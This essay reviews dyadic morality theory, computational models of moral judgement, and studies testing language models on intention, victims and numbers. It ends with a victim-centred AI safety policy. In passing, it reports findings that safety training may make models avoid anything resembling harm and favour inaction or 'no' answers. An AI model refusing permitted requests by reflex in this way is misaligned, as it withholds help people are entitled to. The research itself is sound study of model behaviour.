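Varshney defines dyadic completion as an operation that takes everything a person has observed and returns an agent and a patient. Someone who sees a crime without a victim may supply "society" as the victim, and someone who sees suffering without a culprit may blame the government or fate.

The operation has no rule for choosing the victim or deciding how vulnerable it is. A man who dislikes flag-burning could give the nation a P of 0.1 or 0.9, and either value would fit the formula. The equations also don't show what triggers completion. Since completion can start from a judgement that an act is wrong, they should include a link from W back to P. Varshney adds links between A and P and from S to A, but omits this one, which is the step that Gray's group and Haidt's camp argue about most.

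The link from S to A represents people inferring intention from suffering. Varshney supports this with the side-effect effect, from Knobe's story of the chairman and the environment. One of Varshney's equations makes inferred intention depend on whether the outcome was good or bad, but does not specify how. Another is a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence: Pr(A | S, H) ∝ Pr(S | A, H) × Pr(A). In words, the probability of an intention, given the suffering and the harm, is proportional to how likely that suffering would be under that intention, multiplied by how likely the intention seemed beforehand.

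Nothing in the rule distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Suppose that an observer starts with a 20 per cent belief that the chairman intends to affect the environment. She thinks that the effect will occur 90 per cent of the time if he intends it and 60 per cent of the time if he doesn't. When she learns that it occurred, her belief rises to:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 = 27 per cent

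The calculation is the same whether the programme damages the environment or improves it, so it produces no side-effect effect. To produce one, the modeller has to use different numbers for the two stories. People who don't want to do harm usually take care to avoid it, so the modeller might reduce the 60 per cent to 10 per cent in the harmful version, which would raise the observer's belief to 69 per cent. That assumption is reasonable, but the effect comes entirely from it.

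A more basic problem is that, in the equations Varshney starts from, suffering depends on vulnerability and harm but not on intention. Once the observer knows how much harm the action did, she can learn nothing more about the chairman's intention from the suffering. The 90 and 60 per cent would therefore have to be equal, and her belief would stay at 20 per cent.

The same omission breaks his rule for telling wrongs from tragedies. Varshney suggests that people imagine the agent without the intention and treat the event as a tragedy if the harm would have happened anyway. But harm in his basic equations never depends on intention, so the rule classifies every murder as a tragedy. Letting A influence H would solve both problems.

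### Merging victims into a group

The template allows only two parties, so Varshney supposes that people merge several victims into one. The group's total vulnerability stays constant as the group grows, and each person's vulnerability is that total divided by the number of people in the group.

In the accident with five deaths, a group score of 0.6 gives each adult 0.12. Each death contributes 0.05 × 0.12, or 0.006, so the five together contribute 0.03, the same as a single death. This is hard to reconcile with the Moral Machine, where visitors strongly preferred to save larger groups. Varshney offers dividing the score as an explanation for compassion fade, but it doesn't produce that effect, because total outrage stays the same and only each victim's share decreases.

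A more flexible rule would multiply one person's vulnerability by the number of victims raised to a power, n^β. When β is 0, this is Varshney's rule, and when β is 1, every victim counts in full. A negative β would make the score fall as the number of victims rises, which is real compassion fade. With β at 0.5, the accident that kills five scores 0.067, a little over twice the score for one death. Researchers could estimate β from people's judgements instead of deciding it in advance.

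Merging people into groups does not have to make each person count for less. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) starts from the fact that no decision-maker can keep track of everyone. In its framework, a limited agent sorts individuals into groups and must treat all members of a group identically, but the value of the outcome is still a sum over every individual. An agent that merges five patients on a ward can no longer choose the right treatment for each, but their five deaths would still be five times as bad as one.

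Varshney sets a company's vulnerability at practically zero, because a company can't feel pain, and uses this to explain why corporate fraud feels less wrong than assault. But if P is zero, W is also zero, so by his formula defrauding a company isn't wrong at all, unless the observer thinks of shareholders or employees.

### Models fitted to human judgements

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how observers work out what someone intends in a trolley case, and compares the model with people's judgements. An outcome counts as intended if the person would have chosen differently without it. In the switch case, the bystander would still divert the trolley if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. She would not divert it if the main track were empty, so she intends to save the five.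 In the loop case, she needs the trolley to hit the man, so the model treats the collision as intended, but not his death.

The model then predicts whether people will find the act permissible from a weighted sum of inferred intention (80 per cent) and lives saved minus lives lost (20 per cent). The researchers tested it by asking 100 people about 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on the tracks. The predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' average answers. This result relied on assuming that an agent who puts loved ones first values a brother as much as 30 strangers. A simpler version with three adjustable numbers instead of five still reached 0.95. The researchers did not report predictions for a fresh set of dilemmas, so these figures may overstate the model's accuracy.

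The sum can also score the four cases, using the constants that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published. If the intention to harm is certain in the two deliberate acts and absent in the accidents, and only actual deaths count, the predicted share of people who would call the behaviour permissible is 9 per cent for killing the child, 11 per cent for the attempted murder, 75 per cent for the accident with five deaths and 80 per cent for the accident with one. Most people would probably choose the same order. The percentages are only an illustration, because the researchers designed the model for trolley cases, but the sum does rate the attempted murder as much less permissible than either accident, even though nobody died. It has no term for vulnerability, so it would give the same score for killing an adult as for killing a child.

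In the Moral Machine the characters vary widely and there is no culprit, so models of those choices have the opposite gap. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives each visitor a set of weights for features such as being young, female or a doctor. The model adds up the weights on each side and turns the difference into a probability of swerving. It also assumes that a person's weights resemble those of others in the same group, which lets it learn from very few answers. Trained on eight choices per person, it predicted the next five better than three simpler models, including one that ignored what people in the group had in common. People also took longer over the dilemmas in which the model gave both choices similar odds.

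Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested how well this approach predicts about 15.2 million Moral Machine choices between groups of pedestrians. A model that only added up a value for each character predicted 71.9 per cent of choices. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 75.6 per cent. They then trained a neural network on the same data and used the dilemmas where its predictions differed from their model's to find what to add. After four rounds of additions, the model matched the network at 76.8 per cent. Because people disagree, always predicting the most popular answer to each dilemma would have been right only 80.4 per cent of the time.

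Two of the patterns they found are relevant to the dyadic template. In a follow-up experiment, participants were less willing to save criminals than other people when the alternative was a dog. Typecasting predicts this if people see a criminal as a culprit even when he is only crossing the road, but so does a simple wish to punish him. Participants also tended to hold illegal crossing against a child less when the child was alone than when an adult was crossing too. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who don't understand what they are doing. If so, the possible victims also have agency scores, which people use even when there is no attacker.

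Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, modelled a judgement that needs no actual victim. In their scenario, John is on holiday at a lake and wants to use a powerful new fishing hook. The fish will die out if more than seven people use such hooks, but nobody else is going to use one, so John will do no damage. His plan was acceptable to 76 per cent of participants when none of the other holidaymakers was interested in the hook, but to only 44 per cent when all of them wanted to use it and held back.

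Levine and colleagues call this reasoning universalisation: asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Their model compares how well things go when nobody acts with how well they go when everyone who is interested acts. The worse things go when everyone interested acts than when nobody does, the less likely people are to accept the act. They also checked whether participants were just copying the other holidaymakers' restraint. In a version where everyone was interested but no number of hooks could hurt the fish, 93 per cent accepted John's plan, compared with 51 per cent when the fish were at risk.

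Universalisation describes only some people's judgements. When participants judged the story repeatedly with different numbers of interested holidaymakers, 55 per cent always accepted John's plan and 18 per cent always rejected it. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish would start to die out. The model fitted this group better when it used people's own estimates of the consequences than when it used idealised ones. Levine and colleagues present universalisation as one method of moral judgement among several. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, groups it with other ways of working out what everyone could agree to.

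John's hook is a harder case for Varshney's formula than the attempted murder, because John doesn't want to hurt anyone and H is zero. Gray's group could say that participants picture an empty lake and its disappointed visitors. But when the researchers asked people why the plan was wrong, only 25 per cent found "because that harmed someone" convincing, while 86 per cent found the reason about everyone doing it convincing. A dyadic model would also have to explain why John's act seems more harmful when other people merely want to copy it.

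These results don't show which model is best. A correlation of 0.97 with average answers is not better than 76.8 per cent accuracy on single choices, because single choices are much harder to predict than averages. The models also cover different situations, and none includes both a culprit's intention and a victim's vulnerability.

### Data for a dyadic model

To fit a dyadic formula, researchers would need stories in which intention, vulnerability and damage vary independently. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to produce such stories in bulk. The researchers drew a diagram of causes and effects and had a language model fill in the details, producing 50 scenarios with eight versions each. The versions differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable,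 and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent it. For ten of the scenarios, they had 100 people rate permissibility and intention. Participants rated harm less permissible when it was a means or was avoidable. The same method could also vary the victim's vulnerability, which these stories don't.

A suitable experiment might use three levels of intention, three of vulnerability, three of damage (including none) and either one victim or five, which makes 54 versions of each story. Some participants should rate how wrong the act is, and others should rate the intention, vulnerability and harm, so that nobody adjusts one answer to match another. To check typecasting, the second group would need to rate both the agency and the vulnerability of everyone in the story. Some stories should involve purity or a problem like John's, where the two-party template is weakest.

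Ordinary rating scales are a problem for any formula that multiplies ratings, because the ranking of two acts can depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose two acts do equal harm, and on a scale from 1 to 7 one scores 2 for intention and 2 for vulnerability while the other scores 1 and 4. Both products are 4. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 6, the products become 1 and 0. To avoid this, the scale needs a zero with a clear meaning, such as no intention to harm. Varshney recommends standard rating questions, or putting the same questions to a language model, and neither provides such a zero by itself.

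The formula predicts that a 10 per cent increase in A, P or H will raise wrongness by the same proportion whichever of them increases, because all three have the same exponent. If vulnerability turned out to matter half as much as intention, the formula would need separate exponents. Researchers could match any average judgement by choosing a new weight k for every act, so they should estimate k from some versions of a story and then predict judgements of the others.

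Researchers could then compare the product with a sum, with a model that includes impurity as well as harm, and with a neural network trained on the same answers. The comparison with the network would show how much was left to predict. The versions with no damage would be the most informative, because everyday wrongs usually involve intention, vulnerability and damage together, so a sum and a product will often rank them in a similar order.

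## Tests of language models on harm, intention and victims

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge collections of human writing. People often accuse, excuse and pity each other in that writing, so a model could have learned the dyadic template without anyone giving it a formula. No published study seems to have tested the theory of dyadic morality directly on a language model, but researchers have tested how models respond to several parts of the pattern, including how the harm comes about and the number of victims.

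### Early agreement with human ratings

Jiang and colleagues first described Delphi, an early attempt to teach a model moral judgement, in 2021. They trained it on judgements crowdsourced from ordinary people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi handled subtle changes of context and did substantially better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. But Delphi inherited biases and cultural limitations from its training data, and its developers recommended combining such models with systems that state moral theories explicitly.

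General-purpose models can also agree closely with people. In a 2023 paper from Gray's Deepest Beliefs Lab, Dillion, Gray and two colleagues compared human ratings of 464 scenarios from psychology experiments with ratings by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The scenarios ranged from good deeds to yelling at a server and much worse acts. The ratings correlated at 0.95, and the agreement held across ages and genders. Some researchers took this as a sign that models could stand in for human participants.

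### Why matching averages proves little

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. Some of the changes affect the intention or the victim, as in these examples, where "GPT-4" is a small version of that model:

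| Original and reworded act | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Shaking a baby / a baby doll | −3.49 / −1.62 | −4.00 / −3.46 |
| Setting traps for stray cats / for rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4's by only 0.42. Centaur, which its developers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, changed its ratings by 1.25 points, hardly more than the Llama model it was based on.

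The original scenarios were also an easy test. People gave the 16 good acts average ratings of 2.4 or more, and the 14 bad acts averages of about −2 or less. A rule that scored every good act 1 and every bad act −1 would correlate at 0.99 with these averages, even though it would score whipping a pony the same as shaking a baby until it nearly died. Dillion and colleagues' full set also mixed good and bad acts, so their correlation of 0.95 may partly reflect the same distinction.

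All four models are now old, and newer ones may distinguish a mosquito from a neighbour. But Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found a similar problem across 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with "your family". Most of these changes made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

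Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Most models responded most strongly to the benefits, while people responded most to family ties (12 points) and suffering (11 points), and less to the benefits (8 points). A model that agreed with people about the basic dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where people did. GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict on 65 per cent of the basic dilemmas and OpenHermes, a much less capable model, on 35 per cent, yet OpenHermes followed people's reactions to suffering more closely. The human sample was small, so the comparison between individual models is rough.

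Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of models' moral competence focus mainly on whether the models match human judgements, and these results support that complaint. A bad intention, a suffering victim and a broken rule usually occur together, so a model could produce the average human rating by relying on any one of them, or on words such as "shame" and "baby".

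### Intention and the way harm comes about

In 2024, Fränken and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ten of the scenarios they had generated. In one, an architect's renovation temporarily deprives residents of a park. Like the human participants, both models rated the harm as less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Whether the architect caused the harm or failed to prevent it made no clear difference.

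The two models agreed less about intention than about permissibility. Their intention ratings correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.63 for their permissibility ratings. In both models, ratings of intention and permissibility were also less closely linked than in people. GPT-4 had written the stories that it then judged. The stories involved only mild harms, so the study provides little evidence about how models judge violence.

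*CORDA* (August 2026) is a benchmark that gives models a ranking of moral priorities and tests whether they apply it. Models followed the ranking more readily when pulling a lever caused the harm than in a transplant case where the harm was more direct. People make a similar distinction between pulling a lever and pushing a man. But the paper suggests another explanation, that safety training has taught models to avoid anything that resembles harm. Such a model could refuse the transplant without taking intention into account.

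A preference for doing nothing could have the same effect. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to advise people facing realistic dilemmas or to answer as those people would. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models consistently favoured inaction and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A model that answers "no" when asked whether to push a man off a bridge may therefore be reacting partly to the question's form.

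None of these studies separates intention from outcome. No published study seems to have given models the full set of deliberate harms, accidents, failed attempts and harmless acts that Cushman and others have used with people. We therefore do not know whether a model would rate attempted murder almost as wrong as murder, or whether outcomes would affect its judgements of punishment more than its judgements of wrongness.

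### Counting victims

There is more evidence about how models weigh the number of people at stake, because researchers have tested many models on Moral Machine dilemmas. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended this research from four models to 52. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas that varied the size of the groups and the age, gender, fitness and social status of their members. They scored models from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger).

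Models averaged 0.79 when they had to reason before choosing, but 0.64 when they chose first and explained afterwards. Six reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, all scored higher than the most similar ordinary models. Further training on human preferences also raised the scores of all four models whose versions the researchers could compare. Models therefore give more weight to numbers when they reason at length, at least in dilemmas where nobody intends harm.

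Samway and colleagues also sorted the models' reasons into eight kinds based on results and eight based on duties. They write in their abstract that reasoning before a choice tends to favour duties, but on average that reasoning was split almost evenly between the two. Explanations given after the choice leaned more towards results. Models relied more on results when the groups differed in size and more on duties when they were equal. This pattern can be explained without a template, since a model that counts lives can't use the count to choose between equal groups. "Save the vulnerable" was one of the duties, but grouping it with equal treatment and respect for the law hides how much vulnerability mattered.

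Moral Machine results also depend on how researchers present the choice. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* identifies problems in how an earlier study by Takemoto generated its dilemmas, and tests small changes in wording on a more balanced set. According to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a chatbot's choice. A preference that reverses when the labels change can't reliably measure how much weight a model gives to children or larger groups.

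### Blame without consequences

In most Moral Machine dilemmas, the possible victims have done nothing wrong. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce tested language models on cases where someone is partly to blame for their own suffering. Two people need the same kidney transplant. One has no history of harming their health, and the other has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The researchers tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. They ran seven with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations, and took the human answers from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues.

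| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the second person responsible for the behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is it unfair to decide by that behaviour? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Share giving the kidney to the first person | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

Most models held the second person responsible as firmly as people did, but chose to allocate the kidney at random. The exceptions included Llama-4-Scout, which almost always chose the first person, and GPT-5.4-mini, which came closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.4-mini still gave the kidney to the second person in about 20 per cent of trials, compared with 3.2 per cent of people. Models also preferred a random choice in similar stories about lung cancer and hip replacement, for which the researchers had no human answers.

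Moral typecasting could explain the human majority if people saw the smoker as a culprit rather than a victim. The models' answers described the smoker as both. But people may think that responsible behaviour deserves a reward and still believe that both candidates would suffer equally. The study didn't ask about suffering, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

Models assigned the second person much less responsibility when that person had no access to information about the risk. Models without reasoning chose the first person 37.4 per cent of the time when the second had known the risk and 12.6 per cent when the second had no way of knowing, while people's answers hardly changed. This difference doesn't show that models give intention more weight than people do in general, since someone who risks their own kidneys isn't trying to hurt anybody.

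Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models' preference for chance reflects a stable commitment to fairness and not just training to avoid controversial answers. They point out that the models' answers describe the alternative as unfair, and that the written reasoning usually acknowledges the person's responsibility before setting it aside. But training against discrimination could teach a model both the choice and the justification. Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence because models don't always base their answers on it, as Samway and colleagues note.

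### Vulnerable groups and political personas

No published study seems to have given a model the questionnaire on assumptions of vulnerability, so nobody has shown whether models rate immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers. This matters for Varshney, whose formula could take its vulnerability scores from a language model.

The closest evidence comes from *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), which tests models for the human tendency to think better of people who have been wronged. On a nine-point scale, being a victim raised DeepSeek V3.1's rating of someone's character by 0.5 points, close to the human effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.9. In a second test, which involved consent, two of four models showed no increase. The first result fits moral typecasting, but it doesn't show which groups a model treats as likely victims.

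Researchers have studied politics mainly by giving models a persona, which means asking them to answer as a liberal or a conservative. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) showed that early models produced moral arguments to match their persona. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that such prompts also affected a donation task, where models told to prioritise harm gave 39 per cent less than those told to prioritise loyalty. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, and found that conservative personas put more emphasis on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal personas on care and fairness.

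This matches the political pattern that moral foundations theory describes, but it is weak evidence for the theory because models may be repeating a description of conservatives that appears in many books and articles. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that most of the models it tested exaggerated how much Republicans value loyalty and authority, with little distortion for harm and purity. Models that had simply learned how Republicans answer such questions should not show this exaggeration.

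For a fair comparison, researchers would ask the same personas how vulnerable they think immigrants, the police and God are. Even then, the models' training data might include the findings, since Womick and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2024. Researchers could reduce this problem by adding groups not in the original questionnaire.

Models also misjudge moral values outside the United States. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which UMass Amherst says was published in 2026, compares GPT models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with a survey of 93,198 people. The models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity. A researcher who used these models in place of participants could therefore overestimate the support for a harm-based theory of morality.

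### Harmless wrongs

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint, describes how GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged taboo acts that supposedly hurt nobody. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do. Their wrongness ratings depended on how much the act would bother them, not on how much harm they perceived. The preprint presents this as the structure of human moral intuition, which Gray's group disputes.

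The result fits poorly with the theory of dyadic morality, but it has two weaknesses. If a model rates all the acts as harmless, its harm ratings will barely vary and so can't predict much. A model's report that an act would bother it may also be only a prediction of what a disgusted person would write. No published study seems to have asked models an open question about whom such an act wrongs. The answers would show whether models name a victim, as dyadic completion predicts.

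The preprint also reports that GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped users who asked for help with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the user had an openly malicious purpose. The user's intention to harm therefore seems to have influenced GPT-5's behaviour more than its own condemnation of the acts did. But a malicious purpose normally implies a victim, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the intention from the effect of there being a victim.

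### Changing one element at a time

A smaller version of the experiment proposed for fitting a dyadic formula could show whether a model weighs these elements as people do. Researchers could write eight new versions of a story in which a lorry hits pedestrians. The driver either aims at them or can't avoid them, the victims are adults or children, and one or five of them die. People and a model would rate how wrong the driver's behaviour is in each version, from 1 to 7. The weight of intention would be the average rating of the four deliberate versions minus the average of the four accidents, and the other two weights would be calculated the same way.

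In this invented example, people give intention a weight of 3, vulnerability 1 and number 0.5, while the model's weights are 1, 1 and 2.5:

| Version | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, one adult | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Accident, five adults | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Accident, one child | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accident, five children | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Deliberate, one adult | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Deliberate, five adults | 5.0 | 5.0 |
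| Deliberate, one child | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Deliberate, five children | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Both columns average 3.75. If a test included only accidents with one victim and deliberate killings with five, the model would match people perfectly. Across all eight versions, the correlation is only 0.57 because, as the weights show, the model responds mostly to the number of victims.

*MoCa* (2023) did part of this by comparing how individual factors, such as whether harm was avoidable, affected models and people. A full test of the template would also need versions in which the driver misses everyone. Researchers should repeat it with many different stories, vary the wording and the order of the options, and phrase some questions so that "yes" means the act was wrong and others so that "yes" means it was acceptable.

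Researchers should also estimate the weights separately for two halves of the human sample, since we can't reasonably expect a model to match people better than people match each other. Repeated answers from one model can't replace a varied sample. In the kidney study, individual models often gave the same answer in most trials.

Similar weights would show that a model responds to these stories as people do, but not that it represents agents and victims internally. Sauter and Schirmer's work suggests a way to investigate this. They identified a pattern in models' internal activity linked to sensitivity to context, and could make context matter more or less by strengthening or weakening that pattern. Researchers could look for a similar pattern linked to a victim's vulnerability. If strengthening it made the model judge the same deliberate act as more wrong, but had little effect on its judgements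 of a smashed rock, that would be direct evidence that the model uses something like the victim's half of the template.

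## Which human judgements a machine should follow

Even if a model weighed intention and vulnerability exactly as people do, its developers would still have to decide when to act on its judgements. Suppose a bank wants software to help with letters to customers who have missed payments. The software could predict which letters customers will find cruel. It could look for people a letter might hurt, such as a widow who will open a demand addressed to her dead husband. It could also decide whether the bank ought to send the letter.

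Before trusting the predictions, the bank would have to compare them with its customers' judgements of letters the software had never processed. Comparing averages would not be enough, because they can hide disagreement between customers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, describes new benchmarks that check whether language models capture the spread of moral opinion in a population.

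Finding victims requires evidence about what happened to people. If the customers never think of the widow, software that agrees with them perfectly will miss her too. The bank would have to find out whom its letters hurt, then count how many of those people the software had flagged and how many others it had flagged by mistake.

Neither kind of evidence can settle whether the bank ought to send the letter. We have no "moral microscope" for observing moral facts, as *Justifiability and AI* puts it, so the bank needs a principle it can defend, for example that being owed money doesn't entitle it to frighten people.

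### How people judge machines

In most of the experiments described so far, participants judged humans. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, tested whether the same act seems equally wrong when a machine does it. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine in otherwise identical scenarios. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town, and the decision-maker can either save half the residents for certain or try to save everyone with a 50 per cent chance of success. The decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails.

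Participants thought this decision was less intentional but more wrong when a machine made it. They also rated it as more harmful. The town suffered the same disaster in both versions, so the harm ratings probably include some condemnation of the machine.

"People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes," Hidalgo writes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, summing up research with his colleagues. They used more than 27,000 responses to estimate how ratings of harm and intention combine to predict wrongness, with all three on scales from 0 to 1. For an unintentional act, going from no harm to extreme harm raised predicted wrongness by 0.35 for a machine and 0.18 for a human. For a fully intentional act, the increases were 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a human.

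The slogan goes too far. Harm alone explained over 40 per cent of the variation in wrongness for humans as well as machines, while intention alone explained 2 per cent at most. Intention explained so little partly because the scenarios included good deeds, which people also do on purpose. It mainly made harm count for more, and did so more strongly for humans. The model also treats harm and intention as given, which the researchers call a "heroic" assumption, but replacing a person with a machine changed those ratings too. Participants were not always harder on machines, and judged people more severely for discriminating in hiring or school admissions.

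Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether mind perception explains the difference. In nine scenarios, 118 British participants judged a human and 507 judged a machine, both called Alice. The researchers described the machine as having high or low agency, and as able or unable to feel. Describing it as having high agency reduced their measure of the gap between judgements of the human and the machine by more than half. Describing it as able to feel made no consistent difference.

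Some people object to a machine making the decision at all. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked separate groups how acceptable it was for a person or a computer to make various decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. For life-and-death decisions while driving, a human driver averaged 4.33 and a computer 2.80. For parole, a committee averaged 3.42 and a computer 1.80. The gap remained when the outcome was good. After a risky operation saved a child from paralysis, participants gave the doctor who decided to operate 3.43 and a computer that made the same decision 2.71.

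Participants' ratings of how well each decision-maker could think and feel accounted for part of these gaps. But giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions hardly changed how acceptable people found it. Limiting it to an advisory role worked better. Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone.

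Accuracy mattered when people could compare the computer with the doctor. Only 7 per cent chose the computer when both had a 75 per cent success rate, but 72 per cent did when the computer's rate was 95 per cent. When each participant rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. The aversion is therefore real, but it can change. The participants were American and Canadian, and they answered years before chatbots became common.

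For the bank, this means a model trained on judgements about human letter-writers could mispredict how people react to automated letters, especially after an accident. This does not show that automated letters should meet a different moral standard.

### The robot and its programmers

Researchers disagree about whether people hold robots and humans to different standards in trolley cases. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people judged it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, while Komatsu and colleagues found no difference. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated Malle's experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, non-significant difference in the same direction.

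In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) also considered the people who build the robot. They used Malle's story, in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Each of 1,002 American adults read one of four versions and judged whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should be done. In the last version, the questions were about programming the robot to divert the train.

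| Who or what participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the plain robot alike, but became stricter when the story mentioned engineers. They treated the programmed robot and the engineers much the same, so the important change was the mention of programming. The evidence is moderate because, although the four versions differed significantly on both questions, some individual comparisons narrowly missed significance. Participants' answers on whether the train should be diverted did not differ significantly between the repairman and either the programmed robot or the engineers.

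Chen and Xie suggest that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may find more troubling than one desperate choice. They also suggest that people may dislike handing such a choice to a machine. In written comments, 12.4 per cent of those judging the programmed robot objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6 per cent for the plain robot and 5.6 per cent for the engineers. A language model sorted the comments, and the researchers treat this analysis as tentative. It is also unclear from the story whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples. People might blame engineers less for behaviour they hadn't written as a rule.

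The researchers conclude that developers have at least three possible targets: the standards people apply to a human in the situation, to a machine in the situation, and to the machine's designer. They call the choice among them the alignment target problem. In this experiment, a majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so all three targets lead to the same action. A shift of about ten points would change the majority's verdict only in a closer case, but it could easily affect how many people felt that a company had wronged them.

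### A rule about who could suffer

Varshney, who wrote the template as equations, proposes an AI policy in which safety rules start from who could suffer instead of a list of banned topics. He would also take scores for intention and vulnerability from a particular community, make one identifiable human accountable, and word messages after failures so that the machine seems less intentional.

He argues against lists on the grounds that developers can't foresee every harm. A list might ban explosives, malicious software and impersonation, but users will still find other ways to cause harm. Under a victim-centred rule, the machine would identify who could suffer from an action, estimate how badly, and assess whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

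Suppose a man uploads a photograph that his former wife took from the window of her new flat, and asks an assistant which street it shows. None of those three bans applies. A ban on locating photographs would block the request, but it would also stop people from finding out where their grandparents went on holiday. The victim-centred rule separates the two cases because it depends on whether someone could get hurt. The former wife has moved and apparently hasn't given the man her address, so he might stalk or attack her. With invented scores of 0.5 for his intention, 0.8 for her vulnerability and 0.7 for the harm, and both constants in Varshney's formula set to 1, the wrongness is 0.28.

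That figure is a poor guide to what the assistant should do. If the assistant counts as the agent and observers think it has almost no intentions, an intention score of 0.05 lowers the wrongness score to 0.028, even though she is in the same danger. If designers also followed Varshney's advice to make machines seem less intentional, the formula would rate almost nothing a machine did as seriously wrong.

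A check for victims should therefore leave out blame. Multiplying only vulnerability and harm gives 0.56, whoever the agent is. The man's intention still matters, but only as evidence of how likely the harm is. Even a well-meaning man could put her at risk by passing the address to a violent relative.

The formula has no term for benefits either, so weighing harm against benefit is a separate step. The man may need the address to deliver court papers. Varshney suggests that when obligations conflict, a machine can refer the matter to a human reviewer or another intermediary. Here the assistant could decline to identify the street and suggest that a solicitor or the court handle the papers, which might meet a legitimate need without giving him the address. Varshney also recommends explaining a refusal by naming the people it protects, but here that could anger a dangerous man or insult an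 innocent one.

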